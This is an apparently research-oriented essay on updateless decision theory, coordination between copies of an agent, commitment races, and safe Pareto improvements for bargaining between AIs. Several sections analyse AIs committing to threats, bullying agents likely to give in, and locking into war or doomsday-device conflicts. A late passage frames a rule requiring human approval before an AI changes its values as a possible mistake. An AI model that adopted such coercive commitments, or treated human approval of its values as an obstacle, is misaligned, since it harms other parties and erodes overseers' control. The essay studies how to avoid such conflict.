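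Suppose there are ten demonstration tosses and all of them land heads. The chance of heads on the next toss is then 11/12, and paying is worth

1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10 = −$0.83.

If Omega bases the prize on what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, the agent should use the evidence and refuse. But if Omega bases it on how likely the agent is to pay across all the demonstrations it could have seen, the agent should pay, as it would if the coin were fair. So an updateless agent should use the evidence if Omega also takes that evidence as given when making its prediction, and ignore it otherwise.

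Copies could apply the same test to calculations. A copy would act on a result if its twin, and anyone predicting the two of them, also took it into account. Demski and colleagues want UDT to treat calculations this way but do not yet know how to make it do so.

Thinking changes an agent's whole set of beliefs, so its policy needs an entry for every set of beliefs it might reach. This is an obstacle because a sentence listing all of an inductor's probabilities is far longer than any sentence the inductor assigns a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra consistency rules for these very long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that UDT1 could work for an agent that is uncertain about its own calculations, given some further rules. A proof would largely settle the question if it also showed that poor early beliefs do little lasting harm.

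UDT1 picks one response at a time, however, which is what caused trouble for the numbered copies. Demski and colleagues give another example. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets having done so, and then presses again, knowing that this is its second try. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it pressed green the first time with probability *q*, then

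green: $10 × *q*

red: $5 × (1 − *q*).

The agent presses red whenever *q* is below one third, and may get stuck with the $5. Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT1 agent would not prefer to rewrite itself, but their proofs assume that it faces no traps like this one. If copies have different inputs, the no-traps assumption already includes much of what needs to be proved.

### The conditions behind UDT1.01

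The *UDT1.01* series restricts the kinds of world an agent might be in. In a *locally affine* world, the effect of an act on the chance of any observation is the same whatever the agent does elsewhere. Without a limit like this, the agent might be in a world that rewards it only for following one exact policy in every conceivable circumstance, and no general method could learn to do well in all such worlds. The restriction also makes worlds much easier to describe. With two acts, two observations and ten steps, describing a locally affine world takes roughly four million numbers, while describing an unrestricted world takes more numbers than there are policies.

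The algorithm estimates how doing slightly more of each act would change the expected total, including effects on other branches, and then takes the act with the best score. The main result is that, at any point, adding a little of this algorithm to the agent's behaviour looks at least as good to the agent as adding a little of any other algorithm. This is weaker than finding the best policy, and it still requires assumptions described in the series as worryingly strong. According to the series, one also cannot simply plug a logical inductor into the algorithm.

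One assumption is that the agent does not expect to lose by leaving a decision to its later, better-informed self. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* mentions an opponent that violates this assumption because it can see a commitment made now but cannot predict what the later self will do. Soto describes the results as assuming that there is not too much information that would make an agent worse off if it learned it.

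The same post warns that selves who have made different unplanned observations can disagree about how their acts affect each other, and so work at cross-purposes. A toy problem from the series shows how this could happen to copies. An agent can take a safe payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster, which pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The chance that the monster is prepared equals the chance *p* that the agent fights. The average payoff is therefore

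(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × (1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p* − *p*²,

which is highest when *p* is one quarter. At each choice, the agent compares its estimate of *p* with one quarter and fights if the estimate is lower. If one copy estimates 20% and its twin estimates 30%, the first fights and the second does not, though both run the same algorithm.

In UDT1.01, which beliefs an agent uses depends on what its act affects. It uses its present beliefs for ordinary effects on the future, but for effects on other branches it uses the beliefs of its most recent self that did not yet know which branch it would be in. It uses that self's beliefs because any later self would see no reason to care about a branch it had ruled out, and an earlier self would have preferred to wait for more information.

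In the gift game, this points to a self that had not seen the costs. In the digit-of-pi game, it points to one copy as it was just before calculating the digit, and to the other as it was just before hearing from Omega. If the copies had already separated by then, these are two different selves, and their beliefs may differ.

The rule also lets an agent break a plan if the effects in its own branch turn out to matter much more than its earlier self expected. One copy might discover this while the other does not. A guarantee for copies would therefore have to limit how much their estimates can differ.

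Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory provides a way of updating that keeps earlier and later selves in complete agreement. An agent scores each policy by its worst case over a set of possible worlds. After an observation, it also keeps track of how likely it was to reach its present situation and what it could have expected if it had not. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent of this kind that keeps the search manageable by choosing from a limited set of candidate policies. But to update correctly, the agent must know what its policy does in the situations it did not reach. For copies, this includes knowing what the other copy does, which is what they are trying to work out.

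### Updating on calculations but not on observations

In a LessWrong exchange with Soto, a commenter proposed setting the free parameter by a simple rule that an agent should update on everything it calculates and nothing it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still cooperate in many realistic problems that involve prediction. It would refuse to pay in the digit-of-pi game, but the commenter did not expect such games to be common.

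Soto replied that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's criticism of the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. The commenter saw no difficulty in drawing the line for an agent with a prior over worlds and an observation channel, because whatever comes through the channel is an observation and whatever the agent works out internally is a calculation.

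That definition is clear, but it can give odd results. Suppose one copy calculates a digit of pi itself and the other reads the same digit off a calculator. Under the definition, the first copy must update on the digit but the second must not.

Soto was more worried that, even if every agent drew the line in the same place, some might gain by being updateless about calculations too, and nothing would force them to give up that advantage. The commenter was willing to accept a theory that loses some value if it avoids the mess of logical updatelessness, and added that an agent expecting such cases could bind itself in advance, perhaps by building another agent. Soto answered that the agent would have to choose how to bind itself before it had thought much, and so might choose badly.

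Accepting a small loss seems reasonable for a single agent, but copies with unequal time to think can lose more. Suppose two copies get $10 if copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. The reverse pays $12 if a certain digit of pi is odd and $6 if it is even, for an average of $9. Copy 1 calculates that the digit is odd and switches to B. Copy 2 hasn't done the calculation and stays with B, so they get nothing. They could avoid this by treating the calculation as part of copy 1's input, but then they would be updateless about the calculation, which the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

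Soto thinks bargaining often has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. The commenter asked for a realistic example in which ignoring calculations would help, but Soto did not give one in that exchange. Estimating how often such cases arise would probably do more to settle the dispute than defining "calculation" more precisely.

### Copies that approximate the theory differently

An agent that can read its own source code can treat how its choice relates to another agent's as a mathematical problem. Humans have no such access, but Kosoy suggests they may have an unconscious substitute, an intuitive sense of which minds count as "you". Copies start with the same code, but they may later learn different shortcuts and so run different programs.

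Updateless theorists also disagree about how an agent should link its choice to a twin's. Using a *logical counterfactual*, it asks what would happen if its algorithm returned a certain policy. Using a *logical conditional*, it asks what it would expect on learning that the algorithm does return that policy. In each case it averages the utility of the outcomes:

counterfactual: Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome would follow if the algorithm returned the policy)

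conditional: Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome, given that the algorithm returns the policy).

The counterfactuals in functional decision theory lead twins with exactly the same algorithm to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. A critic on LessWrong argues that this fails for realistic agents, which can only approximate the theory. One twin might estimate expected utilities by random sampling and the other by rules of thumb. Strictly speaking, they would then be running different algorithms, so imagining a change in one would not change the other.

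In Soares and Fallenstein's example, each twin gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A twin therefore gains 1 by cooperating if the two run the same algorithm, and gains 1 by defecting if they run different ones, whatever the other does. A follower of functional decision theory should cooperate only if it thinks the algorithms are more likely than not to be exactly the same. The critic thinks the chance is much lower, because there are countless ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference means the twins' choices are no longer linked.

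With conditionals, the twins only need to be similar. If their choices match with probability *m*, then

cooperate: 2*m*

defect: 1 × *m* + 3 × (1 − *m*) = 3 − 2*m*,

so cooperating is better when *m* is above three quarters. Suppose each twin thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, and that each twin independently follows the ideal with probability *a*. Their choices then match with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². At *a* = 0.9 this is 0.82 and they cooperate. At *a* = 0.8 it is 0.68 and they defect. So conditionals tolerate some difference between copies, but not a great deal.

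The critic considers two ways to rescue the counterfactual version and finds both fragile. Twins might follow the theory exactly on easy problems, which could include the prisoner's dilemma. They might also settle on one standard method of approximation, but the twin with more computing power would then have to give up some accuracy to match the other.

Another LessWrong writer replied that the argument takes the rules for such models too seriously. On this view, an agent includes an algorithm in its model of the world because doing so helps it predict the results of its choices, and different agents may reasonably build different models. An agent could presumably treat two slightly different programs as one. This is a fair answer for copies with trivial differences, but two copies might disagree about whether they are "the same".

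Conditionals also have problems. The critic acknowledges that theorists usually think counterfactuals give the right answer in Troll Bridge, a logical version of the smoking lesion case. Conditioning on one's own output also works only while that output is unknown, because an agent that already knows its policy contradicts itself if it supposes that it has a different one.

Solving this problem might also help with logical updatelessness. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* describes a possible substitute for logical updatelessness that would work if we already had a trustworthy way to reason about what an agent would have achieved with another strategy.

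An agent may not need to read its source code if it can learn how its own behaviour relates to the rest of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) includes a proof that under the Solomonoff prior, which favours worlds that short programs can generate, an agent's beliefs about its own policy are never completely independent of its beliefs about its environment. Learning about one can therefore be evidence about the other. But nobody can compute this prior exactly, and the proof establishes only some dependence, which is a much weaker condition than the 75% match that twins need in the prisoner's dilemma.

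Researchers have not solved the problem even for agents that can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* reports that researchers have conjectured but not proved the outcomes of specific match-ups between such agents. For copies, the most useful result would be a theorem on how much two approximations of the same procedure can differ before cooperation fails.

### An earlier self that could have predicted the copy

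One popular idea is that copies should defer to the last self they had in common. A LessWrong commenter objects that this earlier self must also have been able to predict how the later one would behave. Someone who knows statistics can ask what they would have believed before seeing some data, and can cooperate with versions of themselves that saw other data. They cannot cooperate with a version that has never heard of the normal distribution, because that version could not predict how they would use it.

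Another reader found this too absolute, since very different versions of a person are still slightly correlated. The commenter answered that an agent must either cooperate or defect, so a weak correlation doesn't change what it does. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and pays a lone defector 10 and the other player 1, an agent should defect unless the other's choice matches its own at least three quarters of the time.

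On this view, copies in the gift game can easily coordinate because their earlier self could foresee all four combinations of costs. It could also foresee that one copy might calculate a digit of pi, but it could not plan for a copy that later learned a kind of mathematics it had never imagined. An open-minded copy might then revise its prior, but its twin would still be using the old one.

Requiring the earlier self to predict the exact act is probably too strict. Demski and colleagues discuss the *Vingean principle*, that a realistic theory must allow an agent to trust a later self whose acts it cannot predict. In one of their results for UDT1, the agent knows only that its later choices will follow the UDT1 rule. That theorem assumes that the choices already fit together, so it does not yet cover copies that have to coordinate. A version without that assumption would show whether an earlier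 self can choose a policy for copies that know more than it did.

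## Whether early commitments pay when other agents commit too

Copies that all find the same policy still have to follow it among other agents. The arguments for choosing a policy early mostly feature opponents like Omega, who examine the agent's policy and respond to it. An agent does better against such opponents if it settles on a policy before they look. But if two agents both reason this way, each may settle on a policy before looking at the other, and their policies may conflict.

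### The race in Chicken

In Chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve. If one visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other can only swerve or crash, so whoever does it first wins. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this kind of contest a *commitment race* in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). It arises among agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will give in to a threat that is already in place.

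In a made-up example of the race, each driver loses 10 in a crash, and a driver who swerves for one who dares loses 1. Each driver can commit to daring without looking at the other, or look first and then choose the best reply. If both look first, they toss a coin to decide who swerves, so each loses 0.5 on average.

| This driver | Payoff if the other commits without looking | Payoff if the other looks first |
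|---|---|---|
| Commits without looking | −10 | 0 |
| Looks first | −1 | −0.5 |

If the other driver commits without looking with probability *c*, the two options are worth

commit: −10*c*

look first: −1 × *c* − 0.5 × (1 − *c*) = −0.5 − 0.5*c*.

Committing is better whenever *c* is below 1/19, or about 5%. So if both drivers put *c* at 3%, both commit, and each loses 10.

A worse crash lowers the threshold, though never to zero. For a loss of 100, it is 1/199. But drivers with accurate beliefs would seldom crash. If each commits one time in 19 and both know this, neither gains by changing, and they crash about once in 361 games. Crashes become frequent when drivers underestimate how often the other commits, and drivers who hurry to commit before thinking are especially likely to make this mistake.

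Thinking about an opponent can be a handicap, because a driver who concludes that the other will dare has a reason to swerve. If the other can predict this, it has more reason to dare. The driver can lose this way without seeing what the other does, by simulating the opponent or just working out what someone in that position would want. Soto describes a player who has only vague opinions about its opponent, notices that further thought might turn up something it would regret knowing, and so commits immediately.

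For this reason, an agent counts as "first" if the other chooses in light of its commitment, even if the other acts earlier. If one driver will commit on Tuesday, and the other works this out on Monday and immediately decides to swerve, the Tuesday driver wins. Kokotajlo describes each agent as learning about the others on its own subjective timeline and giving in to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. When Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves before she does, she is first in this sense if she is certain to dare.

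One commenter objected that a commitment is useless if the opponent doesn't see it. A driver could defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold, and if both drivers wore blindfolds, neither would have a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is like committing to act on one's prior whatever the other driver does. Two blindfolded drivers can still crash if each thinks the other probably isn't wearing a blindfold.

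### One policy, many commitments

An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, because its policy fixes a response to every history it might observe, including those in which someone has threatened it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, also counts resolving to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment, although some people have argued that the theory makes commitments unnecessary.

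All these responses are only as good as the agent's beliefs when it chose them. Given those beliefs, the best policy may be to bully anyone who seems likely to give in, and to give in to anyone who seems already committed. Kokotajlo decided to be updateless when first learning of the idea, but was later glad to have had no way to make the decision binding.

Agents must also decide how long to think before they commit to a policy. If they all thought longer, they would all make better commitments, but each can gain by stopping a little sooner than the others. Demski describes two updateless agents in this position as racing to make "the most uninformed decision".

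### Incompatible ideas of fairness

Commitments that look purely defensive can clash too. In an example from Kokotajlo, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war.

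While the Nash solution maximises the product of gains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly get. To see how they can conflict, suppose that two players, X and Y, can reach any pair of payoffs (*x*, *y*) that are not negative and satisfy

*y* ≤ 10 and 2*x* + *y* ≤ 20,

and that both get 0 if they fail to agree. Along the line 2*x* + *y* = 20, the product of their gains is *x*(20 − 2*x*), which is largest at *x* = 5. The Nash solution is therefore (5, 10). Each player could get at most 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal payoffs. Setting *x* = *y* gives 3*x* = 20, or about (6.67, 6.67).

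| X's standard | Y's standard | X claims | Y claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 5 | 10 | Agreement |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 6.67 | Agreement |
| Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5 | 6.67 | Both claims fit, with some value unclaimed |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | 6.67 | 10 | No agreement, because 2 × 6.67 + 10 is more than 20 |

In the last row, each player insists on the standard of fairness that favours it. Neither thinks it is asking for too much, and each would get at least 5 even under the other's standard. But if both have committed never to accept less than they think is fair, both get 0.

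### Copies that race each other or deal with strangers

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents in general, so applying it to copies is an inference. Copies bound by one policy have no reason to race each other to commit. The policy already fixes what each will do, so a copy has nothing left to commit to and cannot influence another copy by moving first.

That changes if each copy can make new commitments after they diverge. Suppose the copies in the gift game with costs of 1 and 3 can make binding offers. Both would gain from a deal in which the low-cost copy gives and the high-cost copy gives in return with a probability *q* between one half and two thirds. But the low-cost copy wants *q* to be high and the high-cost copy wants it to be low. If the low-cost copy commits to accepting nothing below 0.65 and the high-cost copy commits to offering nothing above 0.52, neither gives and both get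 0.

Different ideas of fairness can have the same effect. Equal gains require *q* = 0.6, which gives each copy 0.2. In this game, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both set *q* at 7/12, which gives the low-cost copy about 0.17 and the other 0.25. The two standards differ by less than 0.02 in *q*, but the copies would lose the whole bargain if each had bound itself to the standard that gives it more. Copies start with the same idea of fairness, so this clash can't arise until one of them revises it.

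Copies that treat their choices as linked have another reason not to race, because a copy that cuts its thinking short to get ahead should expect the other to do the same. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested this as a possible way out of commitment races more generally, but added that designers would then find it hard to decide how long their AIs should think before committing. The link is weaker when the copies have seen different things, as they have in the gift game.

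Even copies that never race each other to commit first can make conflicting promises to strangers. Suppose two copies share a reserve of 10 units, and each meets a different stranger who wants a binding promise of help. If each promises 7, they can't keep both. Their shared policy could have limited each copy to 5, but only if the original agent had foreseen that its copies would make such promises.

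Strangers may also learn about every copy from the behaviour of one. Suppose an agent loses 1 by giving in to a threat and 10 by defying it, because the stranger carries it out. A lone agent that will never face another threat should give in. But if there are twenty copies, and strangers who see one give in then threaten the rest, the copies lose 20 in total by giving in. One act of defiance would be a smaller loss if it deterred the strangers. A copy that considers only its own situation will miss this, but an agent choosing a policy for all twenty can take it into account. A policy of defiance fails, however, if the strangers committed to their threats before they learned anything about the copies.

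### Whether rational agents would race

Soto argued in 2024 that updateless agents may well come into conflict because their priors don't match the facts or each other. In the version of Chicken above, an updateless driver that puts *c* at 3% commits, and one that puts it at 10% looks first. The first driver wins against the second without a crash, but two drivers that both put *c* at 3% crash into each other, although each did what was best by its prior. Updateless theory does not determine what the prior should be. Soto compares such agents to gamblers who stake everything on favourable odds and tend not to last, but allows that updateful agents might lose most of their resources to bullies.

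More knowledge may not help an agent, because its opponents would have become more sophisticated too. Soto therefore thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences would settle on the same kind of updatelessness, or that they could coordinate from the start and avoid commitment races.

Yudkowsky denies that updateless agents have to fear information, and he also denies that rational agents would race to commit first. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Suppose a proposer demands $6 for itself and the responder thinks $5 is fair. Yudkowsky would have the responder accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5, however early it committed to $6.

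The same method works in Chicken. A driver that finds the other already committed could dare anyway with a probability just above 5%. The committed driver would then lose slightly more than 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so it would have done better to look first and toss the coin. At exactly 5%, the driver that does this loses

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

on average, compared with 1 if it always swerved. It accepts the extra 0.45 because opponents who foresee the policy will not commit.

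If opponents don't foresee the method, or sincerely disagree about what is fair, it limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose player Y demands 10 under the Nash standard, and X thinks 6.67 would be fair for Y. X accepts with a probability of about two thirds. Y then expects about 6.67, so it gains nothing by demanding more, and X expects only 3.33. On average, they lose a third of the deal's value. This is much better than certain conflict, but worse for both than if X had accepted outright.

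One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that the other player can do the same in reverse, punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own. Each side is then trying to shape the other's incentives, and the argument gives neither a reason to stop. DiGiovanni has a related objection. Threatening an agent known to follow Yudkowsky's policy may be irrational, but the threatener could have committed itself earlier, when it reasonably expected the agent to follow some other policy.

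Yudkowsky has acknowledged a basic structural problem that he does not know how to resolve, and says he was describing properties a solution would need. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doubts that a solution has to look like Yudkowsky's. Agents may be able to do no better than race as cleverly as possible, or mix racing with trade.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar conflict in 1984. Two people share an island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow it up. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. His former master then forgets about the change and demands a coconut under the same threat. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that threat. Defenders of causal decision theory make the same distinction between a theory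 worth adopting and one that is rational to follow.

Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases well, but is less sure that the AIs people build will be like that. There is some reason for optimism, because bullying is a good strategy only while most potential victims give in. If most agents resist exploitation, an agent that commits to threats will mostly get into fights.

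### A claim that superintelligence could easily escape

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it simulates its opponents and before its reasoning becomes too complex for them to simulate. Each side can therefore choose its commitments carefully without having seen the other's.

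They might still demand too much, so the post proposes a rule for dividing a pie that keeps small mistakes from turning into disasters. If each side commits to taking 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. This destruction increases the other side's shortfall, so the shares keep shrinking until each side has 47%.

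The extra punishment is necessary because a side could otherwise demand 70% in the hope that the other wanted only 30%, and still get 49% if it was wrong.

One can work out the general result by letting *d* be the percentage that each side demands and *s* the percentage it finally gets. Then

*s* = (100 − *d*) − ½(*d* − *s*), so *s* = 200 − 3*d*.

At demands of 51% each side gets 47%, at 55% it gets 35%, and at 60% only 20%. A small overlap loses little, but the losses grow quickly as the overlap widens. The rule therefore depends on the two sides making demands that nearly match, which is uncertain when they have different ideas of fairness.

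The author soon corrected the post twice. On 13 April, they still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but noted that it assumes agents can think clearly about commitments without accidentally imagining their opponents accurately enough to become vulnerable to those opponents' threats.

The more serious correction, on 16 April, concerns agents that have turned themselves into "rocks with an ultimatum", which make one demand and can no longer respond to anything. The post had dismissed such agents because no powerful agent could convincingly become one before others had committed. But an agent could add an exception to its own commitment and give in to any agent that became a rock before knowing about the exception. This would help the agent when it met such a rock and would not encourage others to become rocks. If many agents reason this way, becoming a rock early, without knowing about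 such exceptions, may be a winning strategy after all.

A commenter answered that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If agents generally refuse, becoming a rock stops being advantageous. The author came to think that this might better explain why races end fairly, but also became less certain that they do. The answer works only if the agent could anticipate, even roughly, how others would respond, so it gives no protection against an agent that became a rock without considering this. The remaining part of the original claim is that a rule of gradual punishment can stop a small overlap from destroying the whole pie.

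### Delaying when commitments bind

Boomerang, a protocol proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses the speed of the race by delaying when every commitment becomes binding. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain or an international body, and can withdraw them for a fixed period afterwards.

Two drivers each lose 100 if they crash. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gains 10 and the one who swerves loses 20. Commitments take effect after a waiting period of one minute. After one second, one driver publishes a commitment to dare. A second later, the other driver, who has not yet seen it, publishes the same commitment. If commitments took effect at once, the drivers would crash.

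Under Boomerang, each driver submits a final decision in scrambled form before its own minute is up, and reveals it only afterwards. Only the later driver may make its decision depend on the earlier one's. It can submit "if the other driver keeps its commitment, I withdraw mine", and then swerve once the earlier driver's decision is revealed. To stop drivers from racing to announce their decisions, the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel the commitment.

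The delay also gives the drivers time to find a better deal. The later driver might offer to stop, publicly concede that the earlier driver is braver, and give that driver 1. If both then stop, the earlier driver gets 11 instead of 10, and the later one loses only 1 instead of 20. A further rule makes this possible by letting the earlier driver's decision depend on whether the later driver goes through with the offer.

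Drivers still race to publish first, but losing the race no longer leads to a crash unless the later driver insists on daring, which it might do to build a reputation for ruthlessness. A driver could also announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted proxy to submit it. The protocol's designer says the main difficulty is getting everyone to use the system and making commitments outside it harder or less credible. Copies that cannot communicate and agents that only predict one another have no shared system.

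### Safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers try to make a clash less harmful without changing the demands. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni starts with two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

Conditional commitments may not solve this. Suppose each AI demands 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. An opponent that knows the AI will back down has a reason to demand more, so the AI may prefer to commit unconditionally.

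A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. For example, the agents could bargain exactly as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if they fail to reach a deal. Or an agent could give its successor a *surrogate goal*, such as preventing a harmless event. An opponent then has reason to threaten that event instead of something the original agent cared about, and carrying out the threat does no real damage.

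In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, A and B are negotiating over whose values a powerful successor AI will have. A demands a 50% share. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands are incompatible, so B sets off the device. Now suppose each also commits to try to take over without doomsday devices if they fail to agree and the other has made a similar commitment. Their demands don't change, so neither gives up any bargaining power. They still fight, but the result is less terrible for both.

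All the agents gain if they adopt the same improvement, but an agent may have reasons not to adopt it. An opponent that adopts it might demand more because conflict has become less harmful, and an opponent that doesn't might also become more aggressive. The agents might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents avoid all three problems. Their method leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely to the other's demands. When both AIs demand 60%, each gets at least 40%. An AI that gets exactly 40% gains nothing by demanding too much, because it could have had the same share by giving in.

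| What happens after both sides lock in a demand for 60% | Share each side gets |
|---|---|
| Conflict that destroys everything | 0% |
| The 2025 post's rule of gradual punishment | 20% |
| A fallback equal to giving in completely | 40% |
| An even split, had they agreed on one | 50% |

These results depend on three assumptions that DiGiovanni wants to relax or understand better. The agents choose their commitments independently, so neither can influence the other by announcing first. Each agent believes that opponents who refuse to take part will not bargain harder against those who do. Each can also verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments. The first assumption leaves out much of what defines a commitment race, though DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may not need it.

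An agent may also demand more from the start because it expects the improvement to protect it. One proposed safeguard requires the agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. A stricter one requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would stay out, meets the first requirement but not the second. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter safeguard is necessary.

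The Center on Long-Term Risk published the agenda in April 2026, after a workshop in February, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early mistakes could rule them out. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda therefore includes tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such options, and research into when agents would choose to keep them open.

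If the original agent gave its copies the same fallback before they separated, they would not have to choose between rival improvements unless one of them later revised the fallback. In the gift game, suppose the low-cost copy later insists on *q* = 0.6 and its twin on 7/12. Without a fallback, both get 0. A fallback that gave each what it would have got by giving in would be worth about 0.17 to the low-cost copy and 0.2 to its twin. But copies that cannot communicate cannot check each other's commitments, so each would have to predict whether its twin had kept the fallback. That becomes harder as their experiences diverge.
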